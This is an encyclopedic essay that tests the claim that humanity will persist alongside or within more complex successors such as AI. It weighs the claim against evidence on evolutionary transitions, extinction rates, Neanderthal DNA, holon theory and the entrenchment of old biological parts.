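# Evolutionary analogies for the future of humanity: do later forms of life keep the earlier ones?

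## The argument that evolution keeps earlier forms

Evolutionary analogies for the future of humanity use the history of life to predict what will happen to people once something more complex than people exists. This might be a tightly knit world society, a population of intelligent machines, or a mixture of both. The hopeful version is that humans should survive inside or alongside whatever comes next, just as bacteria survived the arrival of larger cells and single-celled organisms survived the arrival of animals. Biologists disagree about how far this pattern holds in the history of life, and there is also disagreement about whether it applies to societies and machines.

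Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a computer scientist and vice president at Google, plainly stated the hopeful version of this argument at his lecture *What is Intelligence?* (2025), which launched a book of the same name in San Francisco on 16 September. The event included a conversation with Benjamin Bratton, who directs Antikythera, a programme on the philosophy of computation at the Berggruen Institute. In the published transcript, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?*, Bratton remarks that the great transitions in evolution "retain what came before". Later he brings up the common view that humans have had their run and something else will now take over. Agüera y Arcas disagrees. "Because everything persists?" Bratton asks, and Agüera y Arcas adopts the phrase. He points out that bacteria still exist after the arrival of eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus, like ours), and that they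 even gained places to live, since every new animal gut was a habitat for microbes.

He says there were "aggressive symbioses", die-offs and collapses, and he does not want to minimise them. He likens the pattern to snakes and ladders, in which things grow more composite despite the setbacks, and says that what was there before is "generally" still there. He sees the fear that a new kind of entity will replace us as "dominance-hierarchy thinking", the logic of monkey A fighting monkey B for a mate.

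A dominance hierarchy is a ranking among animals of one species that settles who gets food or mates without a fight each time. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the online text of the book's last chapter, describes such rankings as a trick that helps quarrelsome monkeys live together, and says it makes little sense to apply them between species. It is unclear, for example, whether farmers dominate wheat or wheat dominates farmers. Thurston and Agüera y Arcas (2026) have since restated the point more broadly, arguing that dominance is the exception in nature and symbiosis, the close and lasting association of different organisms, is the rule. Even if they are right, a species can disappear without another outranking it, because a competitor eats the same food or a forest turns into a field. Their argument removes one bad reason to expect later forms of life to replace earlier ones,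 but it doesn't address the ordinary ecological reasons.

### Natural selection and the major transitions

Whether everything persists is a question about evolution. Evolution by natural selection needs three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation). Offspring must tend to resemble their parents in those differences (heredity). And some variants must leave more offspring than others because of the differences (differential reproduction). Where all three hold, the variants that reproduce better become more common with each generation. None of these conditions requires DNA or cells. According to an article on artificial intelligence in the technology magazine Stuff, evolution needs only information that can replicate and a source of variation. Because the theory is so general, people are tempted to apply it to languages, firms and software.

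An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so selection can act on it. A rabbit qualifies, but a flock of starlings does not, because although it moves together, it has no offspring flocks that resemble it. In a honeybee colony, most workers never breed, but the colony itself sends out swarms that found new colonies. The definition in the review *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* also requires that the parts of an individual depend on one another, work together towards shared reproduction, and have little conflict among themselves.

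Individuals of this kind can themselves become parts. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a book and an article in *Nature* on what they called the major transitions in evolution, and they listed eight:

1. from replicating molecules to populations of molecules inside compartments;
2. from independent replicators to chromosomes;
3. from RNA, serving as both gene and enzyme, to DNA and protein with a genetic code;
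4. from prokaryotes (small cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria) to eukaryotes;
5. from asexual clones to sexual populations;
6. from protists (single-celled eukaryotes) to animals, plants and fungi;
7. from solitary individuals to colonies with castes that do not breed;
8. from primate societies to human societies with language.

The transitions on the list changed how living things store and transmit information. After a transition, things that had been able to replicate on their own could replicate only as parts of something larger. The Antikythera chapter adds a division of labour among the parts. Szathmáry revised the list in 2015. According to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, the new version has seven entries, from the first protocells (simple compartments that preceded true cells) to human societies with language.

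Several entries on the original list satisfy one idea but not the other. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, report the standard complaint that the list lacks theoretical unity, and they give its last entry, language, as an example. Language changed how information travels but did not fuse free-living people into a higher-level individual. Many biologists have therefore kept only the second idea. They define a major evolutionary transition as an event in which units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new evolutionary individual, which excludes sex and language. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* describes four cases as uncontroversial: the first protocell, the eukaryotic cell, multicellular organisms, and eusocial colonies, such as the honeybee's, in which most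 members leave breeding to a few.

The biologist David Queller divided these events into fraternal transitions, which unite relatives, and egalitarian transitions, which unite unrelated partners. Animal bodies arose through fraternal transitions. An animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost exactly the same genes, so a skin cell that leaves no lineage of its own still helps pass copies of its genes to the next generation. The eukaryotic cell arose through an egalitarian transition. It most likely began when an archaeon, a microbe only distantly related to bacteria, took in a bacterium whose descendants are now our mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy. Neither partner benefited through shared genes, but each had abilities the other lacked.

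In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) observes that fraternal transitions seem relatively easy, since multicellular bodies and eusocial colonies each arose several times. He thinks egalitarian transitions are even more common, but only because he counts every mutually beneficial symbiosis as one. In both kinds, selection comes to act mostly on the collective and only weakly on its members. Bodies tightly control how often their cells divide, and cancer can result when that control fails. People who hope to live on as members of something larger could face similar limits.

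### Why the list is not a ladder

Evolution branches, and every lineage alive today has been evolving for the same length of time. A modern bacterium is our very distant cousin, not our ancestor. Medieval scholars instead ranked everything on a single scale, the Great Chain of Being, which ran from God down through angels, humans, animals and plants to stones. The 1995 list can look like a similar ranking because humans come last, but several of its entries are not on the human branch. No ancestor of ours lived in an ant colony, and plants and fungi evolved their bodies independently of animals. Mills and colleagues write that talk of "stages of advancement" also suggests an ascent from lower to higher, which most evolutionary biologists reject as non-Darwinian.

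The branching picture of evolution gives the hopeful argument its best support. Some lineages go through a transition while others carry on as they were. If each new form displaced the one before it, bacteria should be gone. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* states that the word "transition" does not imply replacement, and that simpler and more complex levels of organisation come to coexist. Biologists made this point for reasons unconnected with the future of humanity, and it is close to what Agüera y Arcas says about eukaryotes and bacteria.

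But if evolution is a branching tree, it also has no inevitable next step, and no particular lineage is guaranteed to survive.

### The incorporation argument

The reasoning in the conversation and the book can be called the incorporation argument, because its most distinctive promise is that humanity will live on as part of a larger whole. It has the following steps.

1. The persistence premise: earlier forms of life have generally survived the rise of later ones.
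2. The combination premise: more complex forms of life arise by combining earlier ones.
3. The continuity premise: culture, technology and AI continue the same process that produced cells and bodies.
4. The conclusion: humanity will persist in the same way, within or beside whatever more complex thing comes next.
5. The value premise, which usually goes unsaid: persisting in this way is good for those who persist.

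The first two premises are inductions, which find a regularity in a handful of past events and project it forward. The third is an analogy that puts the coming event in the same class as the past ones, so that the regularity applies to it. The argument is not a proof, and Agüera y Arcas does not present it as one; he uses the word "generally". Each step can therefore be judged by how well it is supported and what would undermine it.

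There are four transitions on the narrow definition, eight on the old one, and a great many if every lasting symbiosis counts. Agüera y Arcas prefers the last option. He compares the 1995 list to the top end of a power law, a distribution with a few huge events and a long tail of small ones. In the tail he puts the viral genes lodged in animal genomes and the gut microbes that digest wood for termites. Including these enlarges the sample, but with cases that look less and less like the rise of a machine civilisation. The cases are also not independent, because they all happened on one planet, within one tree of life, with each later transition building on earlier ones. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

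#### Persistence

The Antikythera chapter defends the premise that earlier forms persist by going through the evolutionary transitions one by one. It notes that both the older and the newer kinds still exist for each of the last five: eukaryotes did not replace bacteria, sexual reproduction did not replace asexual reproduction, and social insects did not replace solitary ones. The chapter calls the first three transitions speculative because they divide the origin of life into stages we can only guess at. That is reasonable, but the count of five out of five therefore omits the cases where nobody can point to a surviving older form.

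Koonin proposes that life began with the first transition, when compartments that could grow and divide joined with molecules that could copy themselves inside them. In the mathematical model he describes, compartments carrying such molecules compete with empty ones. If the molecules copy themselves without restraint, they use up what their hosts need to divide, the hosts die out, and the empty compartments take over. If the molecules copy themselves once per division, and at least some of them help their host, the compartments carrying them take over. Koonin knows of no empty, dividing compartment alive today. The model and the lack of living examples are weak evidence about something that happened billions of years ago, and life that evolved much later could have wiped out the empty compartments. Even so, the earlier form most likely survived only as a component of the later one.

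The analogy also compares groups of very different scale, since bacteria are an enormous division of life and humanity is one species. Bacteria could still exist today even if nearly every bacterial species alive when eukaryotes appeared had gone extinct. The equivalent forecast for humanity would be that mammals, or animals, will still exist. A forecast about *Homo sapiens* needs the survival rate of individual species, which is much lower.

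Our evidence is also biased toward survivors. Mills and colleagues cite a caution from the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler that a trait may seem to have evolved only once because every other lineage that had it died out. The same bias affects what we know about older forms of life, since microbes that a transition wiped out would have left little or no trace, while those that survived are all around us. Evidence that transitions themselves tended to destroy the lineages that stayed out of them would refute the persistence premise outright. A weaker finding, that persistence holds for large groups but fails for single species, would leave the premise true but of little use to us.

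#### Combination

Agüera y Arcas argues for the combination premise partly from logic. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he says that simple things must exist before they can combine into complex ones, and that this gives evolution a direction in time. On stage, he gave the example of the hafted spear, a stone point tied to a stick, which nobody could make before stone points existed. Likewise, eukaryotes could not exist before there were prokaryotes to combine.

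He also draws on an experiment in which his team at Google filled a virtual soup with a few thousand tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. A computer picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end and runs them as a program in a minimal language of eight instructions. The program can rewrite the tapes as it runs. The computer then separates the tapes, returns them to the soup and repeats the process. Little happens at first, but after a few million encounters, programs appear that copy themselves and each other, even with random mutation switched off. Agüera y Arcas had expected mutation to be necessary and says the result shocked him. He takes this as a sign that encounters between things already able to act on each other can produce novelty that textbook Darwinism attributes to mutation. In a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette in *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he called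 mutation and selection only half of the story of evolution.

The experiment shows that copying can start from disorder, but it is weaker support for the wider thesis. Agüera y Arcas mentions later runs that produced no more complexity than random selection can, and he grants that only a minority of biologists regard symbiogenesis, the origin of new kinds of organism through lasting mergers, as the main driver of evolution. The soup is also poor evidence that earlier forms persist, because the tapes have a fixed length and a program that copies itself onto another tape erases whatever that tape held.

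The larger difficulty is that parts must exist before the whole but need not survive after it forms. Builders need scaffolding to make an arch, but they take the scaffolding down once the arch is finished. Bratton, summing up the book's outlook during the conversation, says that humans will be "scaffolds for what comes after", which is a poor choice of word if he means to reassure. A merger preserves a part only for as long as the whole needs it and has no substitute that takes fewer resources. A critic could defeat the combination premise by showing that much of life's complexity arose inside single lineages without any merger. Even if the premise holds, showing that wholes often discard the parts they started from would be enough to defeat the argument's use of it.

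The first two premises also fit together less well than they seem to, because "everything persists" covers two different fates. In coexistence, an earlier form survives as an independent lineage beside the later one, as free-living bacteria do. In incorporation, it survives as a working component of the later one, as the ancestors of mitochondria did. When Bratton asks whether people will "persist as part of a larger complexity", Agüera y Arcas says yes, but the evidence he has just given concerns bacteria, which persist mostly because their ancestors never joined anything larger. Their success is encouraging for people who remain independent, but it is little evidence of how people would fare as part of a larger complexity.

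#### Continuity

Agüera y Arcas tells the Poggio Lab that multicellular bodies, beehives and human culture are all instances of symbiogenesis. The Antikythera chapter also counts farming, cities and industry as major transitions, with AI as the next. On stage, Bratton asks Agüera y Arcas whether the joining of human and machine intelligence would be a ninth major transition, after the eight listed in 1995. He says yes, and when Bratton asks for the criterion, he answers, "How big a deal it is on a planetary scale."

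That is a criterion of importance, and an important change need not preserve earlier forms. The asteroid that ended the Cretaceous mattered on a planetary scale, and it wiped out many species. If past transitions kept their components, they did so because members stopped reproducing alone and selection began to favour wholes whose members worked well together. The chapter claims some of this structure for modern society, arguing that city dwellers could no more survive alone than one of your cells could. But depending on others for survival is different from depending on them for reproduction. An accountant who would starve alone in a forest can still have children without the city reproducing as a unit. Mills and colleagues report the criticism that human societies fail this reproductive test.

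Agüera y Arcas and Bratton make a more careful claim in a later paper with the sociologist James Evans, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They argue that *if* AI follows the path of earlier major transitions, it will be plural, social and "deeply entangled with its forebears". This conditional claim is hard to fault, but its conclusion depends on whether AI does follow that path. Someone could dispute that by showing that culture or technology lacks one of the three requirements for natural selection, or that it meets them in a way that leaves older forms with no protection. One can always widen the definition until society and AI fit, but each widening weakens the connection to the structure that kept cells alive inside bodies.

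#### Value

Even if all of this is correct and humanity persists, whether anyone should be pleased depends on the fifth step, and the book itself contains the best counterexample. In discussing the farmer and the wheat, the Antikythera chapter cites the anthropologist James C. Scott on how badly agriculture served the health and freedom of individual people for most of the last ten thousand years, even as their numbers soared. It adds that nobody thinks battery chickens are big winners just because many of them fit into a small space. Yet measured by persistence, the chicken is among the most successful birds ever, because it lives inside a larger system that feeds it, breeds it in the billions, and is unlikely to stop.

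Near the end of the conversation, Agüera y Arcas warns that ideas about how things are influence our ideas about how they should be, and that mistaken Darwinian thinking led to destructive policies. Bratton then asks whether he wants a society built on "social symbiogenesis" instead of social Darwinism, and he says "Yes". That answer would be justified if being part of a larger whole were good for the part. One clear case of a component that lasts for ages but loses whatever made its earlier life worth living would refute this as a general rule, and the hen in the henhouse is already a strong candidate.

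## Coexistence, incorporation and extinction

The San Francisco conversation contains two versions of the claim that earlier life persists. Early on, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas talk about what is inside us. Agüera y Arcas describes people as colonies of conjoined bacteria, nested like Russian dolls. Later he defends "everything persists" by pointing to bacteria that live on their own. A bacterium in a pond and a mitochondrion in a muscle cell both have ancestors older than any animal, but they reached the present by different routes, and many other early forms of life did not reach it at all. Four outcomes are possible:

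- Coexistence: pond bacteria live beside frogs.
- Incorporation: mitochondria work inside our cells.
- Survival of parts: some genes, structures or designs survive, although the form they came from is gone.
- Disappearance: the form dies out and leaves no descendants, like the trilobites. If something else takes over its role, this is replacement.

Evidence of coexistence, incorporation or extinction is rarely evidence of either of the others. Mitochondria show that one merger lasted, but we can't learn from them what happened to the bacteria that stayed outside. A gene can also outlast all the species that first carried it, so its presence today doesn't show that any of those species survived.

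### Why there are still bacteria

Agüera y Arcas's best case is coexistence, and his reason is that eukaryotes and animals gave bacteria new niches (places and ways to live). A cow's gut, for example, is warm, wet, almost free of oxygen and full of chewed grass, and nowhere like it existed before grazing animals.

Most kinds of bacteria don't seem to need the niches that host organisms provide. Fishman and Lennon (2023), in *Macroevolutionary constraints on global microbial diversity*, sorted the microbes in the Earth Microbiome Project, a worldwide collection of DNA samples, by whether they came from a host. About 9 percent of the types were found only in hosts, 52 percent were never found in a host, and the rest were found in both settings. Some of the 52 percent may live in an animal nobody sampled. Still, about nine types in ten can apparently live outside a host at least some of the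 time.

If the spread of animals had greatly helped or harmed bacteria, the rates at which bacterial lineages split and die out might have shifted. Louca and colleagues (2018), in *Bacterial diversification through geological time*, looked for such shifts in family trees of up to 448,112 living lineages. They found no dramatic change in the overall rates when animals diversified about 600 million years ago, or when land plants appeared about 465 million years ago. Gains in some groups could have masked losses in others, and the method misses very slow or very brief changes. It also covers only the last billion years, so it excludes the origin of eukaryotes. Within those limits, the result supports coexistence and gives little sign that bacteria as a whole survived because of animals.

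The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained the survival of bacteria differently. In a passage from *Full House* (1996), reproduced in prof-pangaea's *Progress vs. Variation Part II*, he places bacteria beside a "left wall" of minimal complexity. The first organisms had to be simple, and nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live, so lineages that changed in complexity could only become more complex. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random between the wall of a bar and the gutter. The drunkard always ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other way, even though no step aims at the gutter. Similarly, a few lineages can become very complex while the most common level of complexity stays where it began. In a 1997 interview quoted in Emerson's *A newfound respect for the microbial world*, Gould said that for 3.5 billion years Earth had "remained, really, a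 bacterial planet".

On this account, later life did not keep the bacteria, which would still be here if no eukaryote had ever evolved. The two explanations are compatible, since guts can add niches to a world that bacteria already fill, but Gould's gives no reason to expect humans to last. We are a single species of large, slow-breeding animal, far from Gould's wall of minimal complexity. (Roughly) Daily's *Bacteria represent the world's greatest success story* quotes Gould as saying that "complexity and persistence do not work well as partners". Only the explanation from niches could apply to us, and only if whatever comes next happens to create places where people can live.

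### The extinction record

Most species that ever lived are extinct, so "everything persists" is false for species if taken literally. Steve Jones puts the share of animal and plant species still alive at one in a thousand, in his London Review of Books review of *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?* by the palaeontologist David Raup. In *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, Raup (1995) estimates that fossils preserve at most a few percent of all species that ever lived, so the share has to be calculated from estimates of how long species last. His figure for marine animals is 4 million years on average. If the number of species had stayed constant for 600 million years, that would allow 150 complete turnovers, and fewer than 1 percent of the species would be alive now. Raup thinks 4 million years is probably too long, because widespread and long-lived species are most likely to leave fossils.

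Larger groups survive more often than single species. Raup notes that about a quarter of the 4,000 or so families in the fossil record still have living members. But a forecast about *Homo sapiens* depends on the record of single species, and mammal species are relatively short-lived. *Q&A: Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* reprints a table of Raup's estimates in which the average mammal species lasts about a million years; our species is roughly 300,000 years old.

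It matters for the argument whether later forms caused these extinctions. Darwin thought they usually did, and Raup quotes his prediction that "old forms will be supplanted by new and improved forms". The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson concluded in 1944 that one group usually died out and left its place empty before another became abundant. Ichthyosaurs, the dolphin-shaped reptiles, died out millions of years before whales appeared, and mammals spread widely only after the dinosaurs had died. Raup sides largely with Simpson. This supports Agüera y Arcas, who denies that newcomers generally push out the old. It also means that most species died out for reasons unrelated to the arrival of anything more complex, so the extinction record doesn't directly refute the persistence premise. But Raup adds that a widespread species is likely to die out only under a stress too rare for natural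 selection to have prepared it. Humans are widespread, and a new kind of intelligent entity would be outside our species' experience.

The arrival of humans tested how older forms of life fare beside a powerful newcomer. According to *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, fewer than 2 percent of bird and mammal genera have recently gone extinct, and under 0.5 percent in most other groups. Most of the losses were on islands. This is decent evidence for coexistence, with two limits. A genus counts as surviving if one of its species is left, and the figures leave out the many large mammals that went extinct around the end of the last ice age.

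Bacteria also go extinct. Louca and colleagues estimate that 3 to 5 percent of bacterial lineages go extinct every million years, and that for each lineage alive today, 10 to 14 have gone extinct over the past billion years. They define a lineage by 99 percent similarity in one gene, which makes it only roughly comparable to an animal species. The estimates are also uncertain because very different histories of splitting and extinction can produce the same tree of living lineages, as Fishman and Lennon point out and Louca himself helped to establish in 2020. The review *Adaptive radiations in natural populations of prokaryotes* lists two other studies that broadly agree with Louca's rates and one that does not. Bacterial extinction is very unlikely to be negligible, but the estimated ratio of extinct to living lineages could easily change.

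The worst episode for microbes probably came about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthesising cyanobacteria transformed the atmosphere. Oxygen is poisonous to organisms that have no defence against it. Fishman and Lennon write that the change, which took some 400 million years, likely caused a mass extinction of microbial lineages, though there are almost no microbial fossils to confirm this. The oxygen came from other bacteria, not from a more complex form of life. Bacteria as a group survived, some of them in oxygen-free mud, and descendants of such microbes now live in guts.

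Moving into a new niche can also be a risk, because a microbe that lives only in one animal species dies out if that species does. Fishman and Lennon built a model with six mass extinctions, including the one caused by oxygen, and assumed that each killed 90 percent of the vulnerable species. If every species is vulnerable each time, a world that would otherwise have had a trillion microbial species ends up with about a million. If the last five events threaten only the tenth of species that depend on hosts, each removes 9 percent of all species, and more than 10 billion remain. On these assumptions, microbes as a whole could owe much of their survival to the species that never came to depend on hosts.

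### Counting from the earlier date

The bias toward survivors is total for the components of living organisms, because a component that had not survived would not be there to find. A count with invented numbers shows how badly this survivorship bias can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 microbial lineages were alive at some early date. Some merged into larger organisms and the others stayed independent. Here are three possible histories:

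| | History A | History B | History C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineages that merged | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Merged lineages with descendants today | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lineages that stayed independent | 998 | 980 | 800 |
| Independent lineages with descendants today | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Survival rate of those that merged | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Survival rate of those that stayed out | about 10% | 10% | about 12% |

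In all three histories, a biologist today would see 2 lineages living inside larger organisms and 98 living outside. Yet merging was perfectly safe in history A and made no difference to survival in history B, while in history C a lineage that stayed out was about twelve times as likely to survive as one that merged. The incorporation argument works only if the real history was something like A. No number of successful mergers can establish that unless we also know how many mergers failed.

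To find out how many earlier forms of life survived, we have to start with everything alive at the earlier date and follow it forward, because a count that began with today's animals and worked backwards would miss every genus that left no descendants. Palaeontologists can do this where there are good fossils. Raup reports a count by William Clemens of 117 genera of mammals, amphibians, reptiles and fish from western North America just before the end of the Cretaceous. Fifty died out at or near the end of the period, including all 22 genera of dinosaurs, while 16 of the 24 mammal genera survived.

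Nobody can make such a list for the microbes that were around when eukaryotes arose. *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor* points out that we cannot know which kinds of life died out early on, and that a form's survival does not show it was superior. A comment printed with *Temporal order of evolution of DNA replication systems* argues that many early cell lineages probably vanished, since many animal lineages and many species of *Homo* have. The commenter's example is a group of early relatives of eukaryotes that lacked mitochondria, which eukaryotes with mitochondria probably eliminated. The commenter labels this as opinion. If it is right, the new cells coexisted with distant bacteria but wiped out their closest relatives, which presumably lived most like them. That is a worrying precedent for humans if the newcomer does what humans do.

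### What is left of the Neanderthals

Our own species has also lost its closest relatives. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, and researchers still argue about why they died out. Before dying out, they had children with modern humans who had spread out of Africa, so roughly 1 to 3 percent of the genome of each person of non-African descent comes from Neanderthals.

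Much more than 3 percent of the Neanderthal genome survives in living people, because different people carry different pieces of it. Vernot and Akey (2014), in *Resurrecting Surviving Neandertal Lineages from Modern Human Genomes*, searched the DNA of 379 Europeans and 286 East Asians. They first looked for long stretches that differ sharply from the usual human versions, as expected of DNA from a long-separated population. They then compared these stretches with a Neanderthal genome and kept the ones that matched better than expected by chance. The University of Washington's *Neanderthal lineages excavated from modern human genomes* (2014) explains that doing the search before the comparison provided a check on the search's accuracy.

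The 665 people carried an average of about 23 million letters of Neanderthal DNA each, or more than 15 billion in total. Many people carried the same pieces, so the distinct pieces added up to only about 600 million letters, or 20 percent of the Neanderthal genome. Simulations by Vernot and Akey suggest that everyone alive today, combined, carries between 35 and 70 percent of it.

Neanderthals survive only as pieces of DNA in living people. Vernot and Akey therefore write of "surviving" lineages in their title, meaning lineages of DNA, and of "extinct groups" in their abstract. This isn't coexistence, because there are no Neanderthal populations. One could argue for incorporation, since some of the DNA appears to be useful to us. A Neanderthal version of a region containing *BNC2*, a gene linked to skin colour, has a frequency of about 70 percent in Europeans. But a mitochondrion is still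 a recognisable unit that divides and does its old job, while the Neanderthal pieces average 57,000 letters in a genome of 3 billion and don't add up to a complete Neanderthal genome in any living person.

The surviving Neanderthal DNA is also not a representative sample of the Neanderthal genome. Large regions of our genome contain hardly any of it, including about 17 million letters around *FOXP2*, a gene important for speech and language. Vernot and Akey infer that interbreeding did some harm, and that selection removed the Neanderthal DNA responsible. The DNA that remains suited the descendants or at least didn't hurt them. If something similar happened to us, a researcher in the far future might recover most of the human genome, but there might be nobody left whom we would recognise as human.

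### Holons and "transcend and include"

Some philosophers have claimed that a later form always contains the earlier one, which would make incorporation a law. The idea goes back to the writer Arthur Koestler, who coined the word "holon" in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) for anything that is both a whole and a part. A heart, for example, is a whole made of tissues and a part of a body. Koestler developed the scheme further in *Some general properties of self-regulating open hierarchic order (SOHO)* (1969), using it to explain an organism's tendencies to assert itself and to integrate into something larger.

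The American philosopher Ken Wilber extended the scheme to nearly everything, from atoms to cultures, in *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality* (1995). Integral World's *The Twenty Tenets* reproduces his list of principles, one of which is that each new holon "transcends but includes its predecessor". Wilber also gives a test for which of two types of holon is lower. Destroying every holon of one type also destroys everything above it, but nothing below it.

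The test works well for cells in general. Animals could not exist without cells, but amoebas and yeast would still exist if there were no animals. It works less well for particular kinds of cells. If all animals vanished, nerve cells would vanish with them, and so presumably would many of the microbes that live only in hosts. The reassuring half of Wilber's rule, that the lower level survives the loss of the higher one, therefore holds only if some members of the lower level live independently alongside the higher one. The rule also concerns types and gives no assurance about individuals. In *Holons, Heaps and Artifacts*, an essay on Wilber's scheme, Kofman observes that a person can take an antibiotic and kill a good part of their gut bacteria without regard to any supposed rights of the bacteria.

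The word "predecessor" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a component or an earlier stage. The ecologist Stan Rowe complains that Koestler and Wilber mix up these two kinds of order. Organs contain tissues and tissues contain cells, all existing at the same time, with signals passing up and down between them. Stages in development or evolution follow one another, and the later one can't act on the earlier. An oak grows from an acorn but doesn't contain it. Andrew Smith, in a critique on Integral World, likewise distinguishes levels, which include what is below them, from stages, which transform what came before and "may or may not include" it. *Homo erectus* came before us but is not one of our components. Wilber concedes, in the preface to his second edition, that the destruction rule may be just a definition. If "lower" means "what the other thing can't exist without", the rule is true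 by definition and can't be used to predict who will survive.

Applied to machines, Wilber's test makes people the lower level and machines the higher. If everyone died tomorrow, there would be no one to run power stations, make chips or do repairs, and computers would soon stop working. If all computers vanished instead, the result would be catastrophic, but the human species would very likely survive. Kofman rejects this use of the scheme. He holds that a computer is an artifact with no inner experience, so a human plus a computer is not a higher holon, and that treating the combination as one turns the person into a disposable component. His objection depends on machines not being conscious, which is disputed.

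A simpler problem with Wilber's test doesn't depend on consciousness. Human head lice live only on humans, so they would die out if humans did, but humans would survive the loss of the lice. By Wilber's test, lice are a higher level that transcends and includes humanity. The test detects one-sided dependence, which can exist without inclusion and can also end. If machines could mine, manufacture, generate power and repair themselves without human help, they would survive the loss of all humans, and by the same test people would no longer be a level beneath them.

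## Old parts inside new organisms

Some people today carry Neanderthal DNA, about 40,000 years after the Neanderthals died out. All known cells use nearly the same genetic code, which has lasted for billions of years, although the first organisms to use it are long gone. Whether this should reassure anyone depends on why some parts last and others disappear.

### Tinkering

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob (1977) gave a classic explanation of why organisms contain so many old parts. He compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who uses whatever is lying around and might turn a broken chair into a radio cabinet. An engineer starts with a plan and has materials and tools made to suit it, but natural selection can only favour variants of organisms that already exist.

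One of Jacob's examples is the lung. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant, oxygen-poor pools began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger gullet surface absorbed more oxygen, so selection favoured pouches in the wall, which over time grew into lungs. The fish had to survive and breed at every stage, so lungs had to develop through changes to the existing gullet.

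Jacob applied the same reasoning to genes, and thought there was practically no chance of a working protein arising from a random stretch of DNA. Biologists have since found some genes that arose from noncoding DNA, but modified copies of existing genes are much more common. A copying error leaves an organism with two copies of a gene. One keeps doing the old job while the other accumulates mutations, a few of which turn out to be useful. In *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced this process by comparing brain cells from humans, mice, lizards, lampreys and amphioxus, a small fish-like animal without a backbone. Early vertebrates duplicated their whole genome, and the surviving copies are especially likely to be active in one type of brain cell and not in others. Most families of vertebrate brain cells seem to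 date from that period and have lasted ever since.

Tinkering explains why old material turns up in new organisms, but it doesn't preserve that material unchanged. A piece of jaw became part of the mammalian ear and no longer helps with chewing. Jacob would also have objected to the continuity premise. He wrote that attempts to explain cultural or social change by a mechanism like natural selection seemed bound to fail, because "the rules of the game differ at each level".

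### Parts that hardly change

Some old parts have kept both their structure and their function. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene from DNA into RNA, a closely related molecule. A molecular machine called a ribosome then reads the RNA three letters at a time. Each three-letter group, or codon, stands for either one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or the end of the protein. The genetic code, which matches the 64 codons to their meanings, is almost identical in bacteria, oak trees and people.

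In *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (1968), Francis Crick proposed that early life added amino acids to the code until it "became frozen in its present form". By then, cells relied on many finely adjusted proteins. Giving one codon a new meaning would have altered every protein whose gene contained that codon, and would probably have killed the organism. Crick called this the "frozen accident" because, on the extreme version of his theory, the original assignments were made by chance.

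If Crick was right, the code should be easiest to change in organisms with few genes, because a change would disrupt less. Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, discusses a survey of 23 variant codes that fit this expectation fairly well. They occur mainly in bacteria with small genomes and in organelles such as mitochondria. Each variant alters one or two codons, usually stop signals or codons for rare amino acids. The standard code is also good at limiting the damage from errors, though not the best possible. Fewer than one in a million random rearrangements would do as well, but there are so many possible codes that billions would do better.

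Koonin gives a second reason why the genetic code stayed the same. Microbes often pick up genes from one another, and a microbe with a different code would misread them. This would have favoured a single shared code early on, and it still puts any lineage that changes its code at a disadvantage.

The machinery that reads the genetic code is about as old as the code itself. Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern (2017), in *What Froze the Genetic Code?*, describe this machinery as mostly unchanged for over three billion years.

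Animals also share Hox genes, which control which structures develop where along an embryo from head to tail. A fault in one of them can give a fruit fly legs where its antennae should be. Flies and mammals have recognisably the same family of Hox genes. *What is Evo-Devo?* quotes biologists who recall how unexpected this was, and who trace a field of research to the discovery in the early 1980s. Both groups inherited the genes from a common ancestor that lived more than half a billion years ago. Nobody knows exactly what that animal looked like, because only its descendants and some of its genes are left.

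### Entrenchment

Crick's reasoning about the code applies to any part on which many others depend. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, call this condition generative entrenchment. To measure it, draw an organism as a network, with an arrow from each part or process to whatever it affects. Then pick a part and count how many others you can reach by following the arrows. The higher the count, the more entrenched the part is. Entrenchment builds up in steps:

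1. A new part appears. Little depends on it yet, so it can still change or disappear without much harm.
2. Other parts evolve that work only if the first one is there and behaves as usual.
3. A mutation that changes the first part now disturbs these dependents too.
4. Organisms with such mutations tend to leave fewer offspring, so the old part stays as it is, and still more parts come to depend on it.

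An old part's protection against change grows quickly with the number of parts that depend on it. Suppose a change to the old part has a 0.05 probability of breaking each dependent, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* dependents survive is then 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 0.90 for two dependents, 0.60 for ten, and 0.006 for a hundred. Even a change that breaks nothing has to bring some benefit before selection will favour it.

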